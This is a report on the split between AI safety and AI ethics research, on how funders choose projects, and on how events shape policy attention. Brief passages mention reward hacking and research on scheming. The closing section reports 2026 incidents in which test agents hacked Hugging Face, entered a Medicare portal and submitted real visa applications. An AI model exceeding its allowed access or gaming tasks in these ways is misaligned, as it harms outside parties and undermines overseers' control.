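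The groups also largely agreed about how serious each risk was. The only difference was that governance researchers thought the risks were more imminent. Some interviewees were still suspicious of unfamiliar methods. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale could not see how much they might learn from a careful study of ten people.

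Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists to bring the fields together. Those who agreed to be interviewed were probably already sympathetic to research on people. The gap between the fields is therefore likely to be larger than it is in this sample. Even in this sample, the technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than the sociotechnical and governance researchers did.

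Researchers disagree more deeply about how much evidence anyone needs before acting. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, point out that researchers tolerate different amounts of scientific uncertainty. Suppose a current model finds a way to score highly on a task without doing it. One researcher takes this as a small-scale proof of what a much more capable system might do, while another thinks nobody can extrapolate from current models to such systems. More experiments on current models will not settle this argument, because the two disagree about whether such experiments are relevant.

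The communities also publish in different places. Ethics researchers have had AIES and FAccT since 2018, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Safety researchers built other institutions instead, and Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied four of them: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In an abstract reproduced by Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), they argue that these activities hold the community together and reinforce its moral convictions and claims to knowledge. A student can discover AI safety through a forum, get career advice and enter a prize competition without meeting anyone who studies discrimination. Ahmed and colleagues add that members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations ensure that they keep a say in debates about AI.

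When several advisers who learned the subject in the same places agree, an official should give their agreement less weight than agreement among several independent advisers. This separateness doesn't make the community's conclusions false. Cancer researchers also have their own journals, prizes and career paths.

Career concerns also influence what some researchers study. A doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that an adviser cared only about benchmarks and achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the student slipped social questions into a thesis that still looked like standard AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studying people because she feared that colleagues would dismiss it as "woman" research. Across the survey, though, participants rated lack of time as the most important obstacle, followed by lack of funding, and put damage to their careers among the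 least important.

### Computer scientists who study society on their own

Collaboration between disciplines may be declining even as computer scientists take more interest in society. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, examined 101,919 AI papers posted to a large preprint server between 2014 and 2024. They inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications, then trained a classifier to find sentences that expressed an ethical value or social concern.

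In teams that included a social scientist or humanist (but no natural scientist), societal content made up an average of 20.9% of the text that Markus and colleagues analysed, compared with 7.8% in teams of only computer scientists and engineers. Yet the share of all societal content written by teams of only computer scientists and engineers grew from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanists fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

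This does not mean that social scientists have stopped working on AI, because the figures are shares of a rapidly growing total and many social scientists publish in journals that the study did not cover. Markus and colleagues also count healthcare as a social concern. Medical imaging was one of the most common topics they found, and computer scientists do not obviously need a sociologist's help to improve the reading of hospital scans. They also suggest that some of the people they classed as computer scientists may be computational social scientists, who apply computing to social questions.

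Their finding is more worrying for critical AI research than for AI ethics in general. Computer scientists can measure bias in a model without outside help, and many do it well. They are less likely to ask whether an agency should have bought the model, or who profits from it. A funder who counts papers on fairness could conclude that research on the social side of AI is thriving even as those questions disappear from the technical literature.

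### What separation gains and costs

AI safety researchers had good reasons to build their own institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that until quite recently most academics dismissed work on alignment as fringe. A researcher who had waited for a computer science department to take the subject seriously might have waited a decade. Separate organisations gave people with this interest training, colleagues and money. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also pays for much of this work.)

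Separation also saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time newer models may have come out. On forums such as LessWrong, researchers can get detailed criticism within days. An organisation can also hire more quickly when its staff already know the candidates.

Going without peer review matters less than an outsider might imagine. Reviewing is unpaid and difficult, and so many overworked reviewers have handed it to chatbots that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, condemned the practice in its publication rules. Mainstream machine-learning researchers also rely on preprints. AI safety differs mainly in who reads the preprints and feels free to criticise them.

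Those readers tend to share assumptions. According to Transformer, language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out what a model's internal parts do) ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. Transformer also cites a paper that compares research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes. The ape researchers often saw what they hoped to see. The paper warns that a small, overlapping group of authors who expect very powerful AI soon may over-interpret their models' behaviour in the same way.

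The comparison is a warning rather than a finding, and the paper that makes it treats scheming as a serious risk. Neither the comparison nor the complaints about reinvention can show that research from inside the community contains more errors than conference papers do. But the comparison points to a practical problem for officials. They usually can't check a technical claim themselves, so they have to ask whether anyone with a reason to doubt it has tried to disprove it, and a small community may have no such person.

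This problem is worse inside companies. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. Outside checking would therefore help safety researchers as well as their critics.

Separation also hurts AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe engineers' objection that calls for justice or inclusion often give them nothing they can build into a model. Working more closely with engineers might turn some of these demands into specifications, but it might also mean discarding whatever can't be specified, which is a good reason for critical researchers in particular to keep some distance. The familiar charge that long-term risks distract from present harms makes closer work even harder, because it implies that the other field's success is a loss.

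### Agreeing without sharing reasons

Stix and Maas propose that the two sides cooperate on policies without settling their deeper disagreement. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People with incompatible principles can still support the same rule, each for their own reasons, as governments did with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such an agreement suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent.

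Two researchers might both support limits on publishing research that criminals could misuse, one because language models could spread misinformation now and the other because openly published methods might someday help someone build a dangerous advanced system. They could draft the same policy without agreeing which danger is greater. Stix and Maas see similar opportunities for cooperation on military AI, disinformation and protection from surveillance.

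Stix and Maas base their case for unity on three historical examples. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to set shared standards for recombinant DNA, and a group of technical and social scientists helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, Stix and Maas suggest, missed a chance to shape policy. Three chosen examples can't establish that unity was the cause. The scientists who opposed missile defences also agreed on much more than a single policy, so their success is weak evidence that an agreement can work when the deeper dispute is left unresolved.

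Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result would be an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which would hide the disagreement and still leave a regulator without guidance. They therefore want any agreement to name a concrete measure, such as a certification scheme with specified tests.

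*Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from AlgorithmWatch, a group that works on present harms, accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but rejects AGI as the sole focus. An organisation with that view could support an incident-reporting law alongside people who worry about extinction. Stix and Maas sketch possible agreements of this kind and point to several years of joint campaigning on military AI, but they don't test whether any agreement changed a policy.

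Others have put more hope in shared venues and tests. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that a model could pass only by both resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards and treating different groups fairly. They also want conference review panels to include reviewers from both safety and ethics. Their paper appeared in the IASEAI proceedings in July 2026, so at least one joint venue now publishes research on the divide. However, they noticed that even IASEAI's call for papers had put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

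Bo and colleagues' interviews provide the best evidence on whether IASEAI works, and that evidence is mixed. Interviewees valued having such a conference, but some felt that it reflected safety more than ethics because the safety groups had the money and the presence. One said that the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". None of these studies examined whether people who meet there go on to write papers together.

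A joint conference also can't fund joint research. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees lost a major grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI. That study was estimated to cost $300,000, while another interviewee put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000. A third, who helps review grant applications, had seen funders begin to make room for sociotechnical work.

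## How funders choose what to support

One study of how people interact with AI costs as much as about 300 computational papers, according to estimates that Bo and colleagues heard in their interviews. Cost alone doesn't show which is the better use of money, so funders also need some idea of what each project would achieve. Foundations often compare whole research areas before they look at any proposal, while public agencies mostly leave the judgement to panels of experts. Companies have to satisfy customers and investors, and rarely explain their choices to anyone else.

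### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from people influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They favour subjects that are important, tractable (more money would bring progress) and neglected (few others fund them). Open Philanthropy chose its focus areas this way long before it became Coefficient Giving in 2025.

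The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt turned these criteria into three ratios, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours popularised his version:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars spent

Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is what the funder wants to know.

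Suppose funders spend $20 million a year on one field and $180 million on another. An extra $1 million would increase funding for the first by 5% and for the second by 0.56%, so the first looks nine times more neglected. If the problems are equally important and tractable, the money should go to the first. But if funders counted both as a single $200 million field, the extra $1 million would increase its funding by 0.5% wherever the money went, and the comparison would no longer favor the first.

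In principle this boundary shouldn't matter. Suppose solving either problem would do 100 units of good, and a 1% increase in a field's resources solves 0.1% of its problem. An extra $1 million then does 0.5 units of good in the small field and about 0.056 in the large one, and merging the fields on paper changes neither amount. After the merger, the same $1 million solves nine times as much of the combined problem if it goes to the small field, so the ninefold difference moves from neglectedness to tractability.

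A funder can look up spending but has to guess at tractability. If she uses the field's combined spending and gives everything in the field the same tractability score, she will miss differences within it. She can just as easily make the opposite mistake, because almost any subject looks neglected if she defines it narrowly enough. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety puts loss of control and discrimination in one field, while the British government's current remits put them in two, so the same proposal could score quite differently depending on which definition the funder adopts.

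Foundations still have good reasons to look for neglected subjects. The first funder in a field can pay for its best projects, leaving later funders to choose among the rest. A grant also achieves less if another donor would have paid anyway. Neglect is quick to assess, since a foundation can roughly compare how neglected malaria and AI are before it spends months investigating either.

One objection is that the first dollars in a field aren't always the most useful. A new field may need trained researchers, shared data and somewhere to publish before individual projects are worth much, in which case early spending makes later spending more productive. Other donors may also have stayed away because nothing works. The tractability ratio should reflect this, but it is hardest to estimate in a field few people have tried.

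Most of the disagreement about AI is over importance, and the test cannot settle it. If a foundation's staff disagree about the chance of catastrophe, they will still disagree after doing the rest of the calculation.

The test also suits some kinds of research better than others. A funder can imagine solving 10% of the problem of wrongful benefit refusals, but it is much harder to say what would count as 10% of an answer to who should control welfare software. A funder who applies the test strictly may therefore pass over critical AI research without deciding that it is unimportant.

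### What the published totals include

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The foundation was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

Growth on this scale is awkward for a funder that still says it wants progress on "the most important and neglected problems". If a whole field's resources grow sixfold, an extra dollar adds only one-sixth as much in percentage terms. That dollar may still do more good than it would elsewhere, but it should do less good than before unless the work has become more important or more tractable. The head of the foundation's AI safety grantmaking gives some reasons to think it has: many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and organisations that expand today will be ready to use future donors'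 money. The head acknowledges that the forecasts behind the first reason are uncertain, but says most of the work would be worth doing even if powerful AI took much longer to arrive.

The $1 billion covers technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which broadly means training people and starting organisations. The figure is a total of commitments, some of which are spread over years. For example, Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Some foundations also pay for fellowships that place AI specialists in government offices.

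The total excludes some of Coefficient Giving's spending on AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a separate call, worth $10–30 million, for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. Outsiders also can't easily check the figures. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 list of funders, relies on Coefficient Giving's public grants because its compiler did not know the total of the non-public ones.

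The nearest equivalent for social effects is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and the Omidyar Network. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced the coalition in October 2025. The money is committed over five years to democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Security here includes driverless cars and automated decisions about credit.

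Most of what Humanity AI has published about individual grants concerns a pooled fund, which is separate from its members' own grants. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes the fund's first awards. About $8 million went to named organisations, and the coalition reserved $10 million for an open call. Two organisations that do critical AI research, the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, received $500,000 each. The Pulitzer Center received the same amount to train journalists, as did Kinfolk Tech for a project on art, technology and how people remember. Another $3 million went to a programme that will bring communities together in libraries to discuss AI.

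Humanity AI's $500 million over five years averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. The comparison probably indicates which cause has richer foundations behind it, but it is a poor measure of research. Neither funder says how much of its total pays for research rather than advocacy, training or public education. The Humanity AI figure also includes grants from members' existing programmes, some of which they might have made without the coalition. Many ethics researchers draw university salaries that neither total includes.

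The third sum comes from public and private funders. The UK's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business are also backers. At the exchange rate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, £27 million is about $36 million, roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026.

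The project funds researchers from many disciplines to work on a narrow subject. Its grantees include mathematicians, cognitive scientists and a team of economists from Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* limits the project to preventing AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security and designing systems that don't attempt such actions. It would not have funded an economist to study how hiring software treats disabled applicants. The £27 million isn't an annual budget. The institute had promised another round for the summer of 2026, but later said on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

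These sums can't be compared directly because one counts a year's commitments, another is a five-year pledge, and the last is a single round of grants. Claims of neglect also go out of date quickly. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time". In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved a single grant of $160 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's whole fund, for Resolution, a new alignment organisation that Irving leads.

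### Finding applicants

The two funders also find their grantees differently. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60.

Coefficient Giving increasingly seeks out people to fund. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff write that they have not received good applications to fill some critical gaps. They closed an open call to spend more time recruiting founders who could fill them. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation.

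Speed matters because the model a researcher wants to study may be out of date before a six-month review ends. But fewer reviewers means fewer people who might object, and a foundation that searches for founders is likely to start with people its staff already know. A good researcher from outside the AI safety community could at least apply to an open call without an introduction. Coefficient Giving has tried to reach such people through Project Tailwind, but that scheme is for people ready to start an organisation, not for someone who needs a year's salary for a study.

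### Public agencies and work between disciplines

Public agencies give proposals plenty of review, but the reviewers often come from a single discipline. According to *Anthroengineering*, British applicants must generally choose between specialist research councils, and American applicants between the research areas of the National Science Foundation (NSF). Each council or area judges a proposal within its own expertise. Applicants who want to involve two councils must first ask whether both are interested, and often wait months for an answer.

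A proposal to study how caseworkers use an algorithm that flags suspicious benefit claims could fare badly with a review panel from a single discipline. Computer scientists might find the algorithm too ordinary to fund, while sociologists might like the fieldwork but be unable to judge the technical half. Bammer argues in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* that such panels may also be unable to judge how applicants plan to combine the disciplines, which is often the hardest part of the project.

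The best evidence that interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to be funded comes from Australia. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014, funded or not. Applicants had to choose at least one of 1,238 research codes and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. The codes form a tree, with related fields on neighbouring branches.

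Bromham and colleagues borrowed a measure of biodiversity from ecology to score how interdisciplinary proposals are. A proposal scores highly if it divides evenly between distant fields, just as a nature reserve does if it has a balanced mix of distantly related species. A project by biologists and artists therefore scores higher than one by biochemists and geneticists. The scale runs from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even split between the most distant fields.

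Proposals with higher interdisciplinarity scores were less likely to be funded. The fitted line implies a success rate of about 20.5% for a proposal in one field, 17.4% for one halfway along the scale and 14.7% for one at the far end, a relative drop of more than a quarter from one end to the other. The relationship held after adjusting for the year, the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university, and it appeared in nearly every field. Proposals that used words such as "interdisciplinary" also did worse.

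These results can't show that the panels were biased. Interdisciplinary proposals may be worse on average, since people from different fields need time to learn each other's methods and may write a less focused plan. Bromham and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they had no independent measure of quality to rule it out. But the pattern also appears outside Australia. *Correcting the bias against interdisciplinary research* reports that interdisciplinary applications to the European Research Council had a lower success rate in each of the first four years of its two main schemes. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* discusses a related worry, that peer review is "probably anti-innovation".

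A recent dispute concerns how the Research Council of Norway chose which national AI centres to fund. The council invited bids from a wide range of disciplines, with NOK 1.3 billion to spend, and funded six of the 50 consortia that applied. Krumsvik and Johansen (2026), in *Trust, transparency, and disciplinary alignment in research funding evaluations*, found that 36 of the 43 assessors came from computing and other technical fields. Only one was an education researcher, and that person was not on the panel that judged Krumsvik and Johansen's own bid, which was about AI in education. The panel praised the bid's plans for randomised trials but also complained that it lacked quantitative elements and might not use experiments.

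Krumsvik led the losing consortium, so he is not a neutral source, though he and Johansen don't claim that one case proves bias. They also don't report how many of the 50 bids were technical. If most were, it was reasonable for most of the assessors to be technical too. But someone with relevant expertise should have read the education bid, and the council turned down a request to add such an assessor.

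Over a career, though, working across disciplines may help researchers win funding. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (Sun, Livan and colleagues, 2021) analysed 44,419 grants that the seven UK research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018. It compared investigators funded by at least two councils with those funded by only one, matching 709 pairs with similar institutions, grants and research output up to 2010. From 2011 to 2018, the investigators funded by at least two councils won more grants, worth more money. In a separate matched comparison, papers by investigators with funding from at least two councils received fewer citations within five years of publication.

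This is compatible with the Australian result because Sun and colleagues studied people, not proposals as Bromham and colleagues did. Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals, so the interdisciplinary researchers in their study may have failed more often but applied more. Those researchers had all won funding from at least two councils, so the study leaves out anyone who sought a second council's support but never won it. A researcher who won an engineering grant and a medical grant may also have run two conventional projects.

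The long-run advantage doesn't help a doctoral student who needs a grant now. Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, studied 154,021 researchers to explain why most science is still disciplinary, and their subtitle points to "career impediments" in biomedicine. If AI research is similar, agencies will receive interdisciplinary proposals mostly from established researchers who can withstand a few rejections, while younger researchers who might have combined technical and social work will choose one or the other.

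Political decisions can remove a proposal before any panel reads it. In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants that did not fit its new priorities, including grants on diversity and on misinformation. Such a policy would put at risk a study of how chatbots spread false claims about elections, or one on making AI fairer to minority groups. Technical safety research was in a better position. In July 2025 the White House called for federal research on making AI systems interpretable, controllable and robust, but researchers can't hire anyone until an agency turns that call into grants.

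### What companies publish

Outsiders know least about how companies choose what to support, and mostly have to infer it from what companies publish. Strauss and colleagues did this for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with six leading American universities for comparison. They searched a large open database for papers that mentioned terms such as "language model" or "GPT", and added papers and posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. Their collection has 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025.

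To find the safety research, they kept papers whose title or abstract contained any of 23 terms, such as "alignment" and "trust". They then used a language model to discard papers that weren't about safety or reliability and sort the remaining 1,178 into eight categories, including alignment, privacy, and ethics and bias. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit according to each institution's share of the authors.

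On that basis, the companies published fewer than half as many papers on generative AI as the universities (1,527 against 3,578) but received about 60% of the citations. The average company paper had 78 citations, compared with 22 for the average university paper. Google DeepMind had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

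Company researchers therefore strongly influence which safety questions others take up. They concentrated on alignment and on testing models, most of it before release. Strauss and colleagues worry that this leaves out what happens when people use the product. They searched separately for eight high-stakes subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, and found only 67 company papers and 217 university papers on any of them. That is 4% of all the company papers on generative AI, including those not about safety, and 6% of the university papers.

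Both percentages are rough because they rely on keywords. A paper counts as medical if it mentions hospitals, health insurance or clinicians, so a paper that mentions only patients does not. But any paper with "financial" in its abstract counts as finance, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. The rest may include many that only present tools for analysts.

The gap between 4% and 6% is also too small to show that companies are careless and universities responsible. Safety research made up a larger share of the companies' output (16%) than of the universities' (12%). The companies wrote 24 papers on accuracy, almost as many as the universities' 28, perhaps because customers notice when a chatbot makes things up. They wrote only 8 on misinformation, compared with the universities' 53. Neither group had written a paper on addiction to chatbots or the relationships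 people form with them.

Strauss and colleagues also conclude that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because their charts omit categories with fewer than ten papers or 150 citations. They also put each paper in only one category, so a company's test for racial bias might have been counted as testing rather than as ethics and bias.

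They blame two things for the gaps: commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts existential risk first. The commercial argument is fairly strong. Only the company has the records of what its users ask and how its model answers. Those records might reveal harms for which people could sue, so a lawyer would probably advise against publishing them. The argument about philosophy is harder to establish from counts of papers. A developer can change a model most easily during training, which is reason enough to study training, whatever one thinks about extinction. (The funders of the study included the Omidyar Network, a member of Humanity AI, so its authors too had a backer with views on which research matters.)

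The method also misses much of what companies do. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. If a company tested how persuasive its model was and reported the results only in a system card, the count would leave that work out. Strauss and colleagues also couldn't count unpublished research. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reports that it was holding papers back for competitive reasons. A fall in publications might mean less research or more secrecy.

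Events since March 2025 have probably changed at least one part of this picture. Strauss and colleagues found hardly any safety research on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a report in August, and Redwood Research's chief scientist helped with an independent investigation. Companies had already published a little on harm outside the laboratory, such as Anthropic's 2025 report on malicious uses of its Claude models, and these two reports add a case of real damage to another company. But the agents were being tested, and the reports don't cover how ordinary customers fare with a chatbot that gives medical advice. Finding out whether that gap has closed would require repeating the count with 2026 papers and including the system cards.

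### Undone science and reasonable low priorities

A subject can have few papers without being neglected. The sociologist David Hess and his colleagues use the term "undone science" for research that some groups say is needed but nobody funds or carries out. For example, people living beside a chemical plant might want measurements of short bursts of pollution, while the regulator collects only yearly averages. Often the research goes undone because the people who want it have little money and those who could pay for it would rather not know the answer.

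A funder may also have turned down the same research for good reasons. It might be too expensive for what it would reveal, or someone in another field may already have done it. Strauss and colleagues found only five papers on copyright, but that is weak evidence of neglect, because lawyers probably publish on copyright in law journals, few of which the study covered.

Rejected proposals would help separate the two cases. If reviewers keep rating proposals on a subject highly but funders keep rejecting them as out of scope, the subject is probably undone science. If reviewers find the proposals weak, money alone won't help. If nobody applies, the problem arises before the funding decision, perhaps because researchers lack training or can't get the data. Coefficient Giving has complained of gaps without good applicants, which suggests that this happens in AI safety too, where money is comparatively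 plentiful.

Humanity AI's $10 million open call could show whether many capable researchers had been waiting for a funder who cared about social effects. To find out, the coalition would need to ask applicants what they had proposed to other funders and what happened to those proposals. Many applications alone would not be enough evidence, because people adapt their plans to whatever grants are available.

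Emotional dependence on chatbots looks like a stronger case of undone science than copyright. Plaintiffs suing Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, allege that its bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, so some people want to know how common such harm is. The companies have the conversations that would help answer the question, but they might lose money or face more lawsuits if they published the results. Psychologists at other universities may have studied the subject, though, and a search limited to six universities and five companies would have missed their work.

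Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved researchers access to such records, with legal protection for those who share them. Funders could share similar records at little cost. The Australian Research Council gave Bromham and colleagues anonymised data on five years of successful and unsuccessful proposals to its Discovery Programme. If foundations and agencies did the same for AI research, outsiders could see which subjects funders had turned down and which nobody had proposed.

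## How events and framing direct officials' attention

Researchers who find funding still have to interest officials, who face more problems than they can consider. A legislature can hold only so many hearings a year, and a minister can read only so many briefs. Most issues therefore stay with specialists, out of public view, until a disaster, an election or a run of news stories makes one urgent. Policy may then change more in six months than it did in the previous ten years. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

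### Three streams and a window

In the late 1970s John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to learn why some ideas reach the government's agenda and others don't. He concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run largely independently.

In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix. They may notice a worsening statistic or hear complaints about an existing programme. A focusing event, which is a sudden and visible event such as a plane crash, may also force them to pay attention. In the policy stream, academics, legislative staff and lobbyists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone with power wants one. The proposals that survive tend to look workable and affordable and to fit policymakers' values. The politics stream consists of elections,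 shifts in public mood and pressure from organised groups.

A policy window opens when politicians have a pressing problem, a proposal that seems to solve it and a reason to act. Policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people who spend their own time and money promoting a proposal, then try to present it as the solution before the window closes. That may happen within weeks, as officials decide they have dealt with the problem or move on to something else.

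Suppose a study shows that a city's welfare software is wrongly cutting off payments, and nothing happens for three years. Then, a month before an election, a newspaper reports that a claimant lost her home. The new mayor wants an ordinance within ten weeks, and her staff can't design one from scratch in that time. They will probably use the draft that a university law clinic wrote two years earlier, along with the studies it cites. A better study that nobody had turned into a proposal will go unused.

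Kingdon's model therefore predicts that officials will mostly use research that somebody has already attached to a ready proposal. Other research can still matter earlier by persuading officials that a condition is a problem. Weiss called this slow influence enlightenment.

The model is much easier to apply after a policy has changed than before. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (Martino et al., 2026) proposes age ratings for songs and concludes that the streams are converging and that a window might be approaching, but people who want a policy will often see a window for it. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) treats the United Arab Emirates' AI office and investments as evidence of a strong politics stream, a standard that almost any active government would meet. A fairer test is to list the proposals that existed before an event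 and see which of them officials took up afterwards.

### The 2023 letters and the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. In May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). *Big bang, low bar* recounts that officials were soon discussing the subject in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. In November, Britain hosted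 the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration about the most capable models.

All three of Kingdon's streams are present here. The new models and the letters supplied a problem. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, wanted Britain to lead on a new technology. Company heads had just warned of extinction, which made it hard for them to refuse to attend.

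At least two proposals were available, the pause and testing models for dangerous abilities. No government adopted the pause. But OpenAI had already let an outside group test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, and in May researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a longer plan for such tests. Testing needed only a budget, some staff and the companies' consent, and it became a main task of the institute that Britain launched at the summit. This fits the prediction, though a proposal also has to be acceptable to powerful people.

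The letters probably had more effect on the summit's subject than on whether ministers took an interest in AI. Without them, a government newly interested in AI that spring might equally have convened a meeting about fraud or jobs. The British government announced £100 million for its AI taskforce in April, about five weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have prompted that funding. The March letter could have, but GPT-4 may have alarmed the letter-writers and the ministers at about the same time.

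Government interest in AI safety faded within about 15 months. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone points to what happened two summits later, in Paris in early 2025. The hosts called the event the AI Action Summit, and the American vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. She suggests several explanations, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition. The British institute survived, but with a new name and a narrower remit.

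### What legislators worried about in April 2026

American legislators had many different worries when they returned to the subject. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held on 16 April 2026, while other members of Congress were debating surveillance powers and the war with Iran.

James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a Republican, asked whether the law should ban AI pornography that uses someone's likeness. John McGuire, also a Republican, worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, raised AI's use in the Iran war, its energy consumption and its effects on the climate. Eric Burlison, a Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.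 Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction".

That spring, many members were already anxious about Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic had limited to selected customers because it could apparently hack into major institutions.

A researcher on almost any harm could have found one sympathetic legislator in that room but would have struggled to find five. A critical researcher studying data centres could have turned to Ansari, and a safety researcher to Crane. Nobody in this account asked about biased hiring tools or wrongly refused benefits, although AI ethics researchers have published on both for years.

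### The agent incidents of 2026

In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other companies then disclosed similar breakouts, often weeks or months after they had happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In June an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, but Australians did not hear about it until September. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August.

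The incidents were ideal focusing events, even though the State Department processed none of the applications and OpenAI's review found no evidence that its agent had opened Australian patient records. Each involved a named company and a story that a legislator could retell in one sentence, and some involved governments' own websites.

Officials responded quickly. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The next day a Senate subcommittee held a hearing, announced in *Rogue AI* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2026), with two model-testing organisations among the witnesses. By mid-October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had told developers to report incidents. It warned that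 "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

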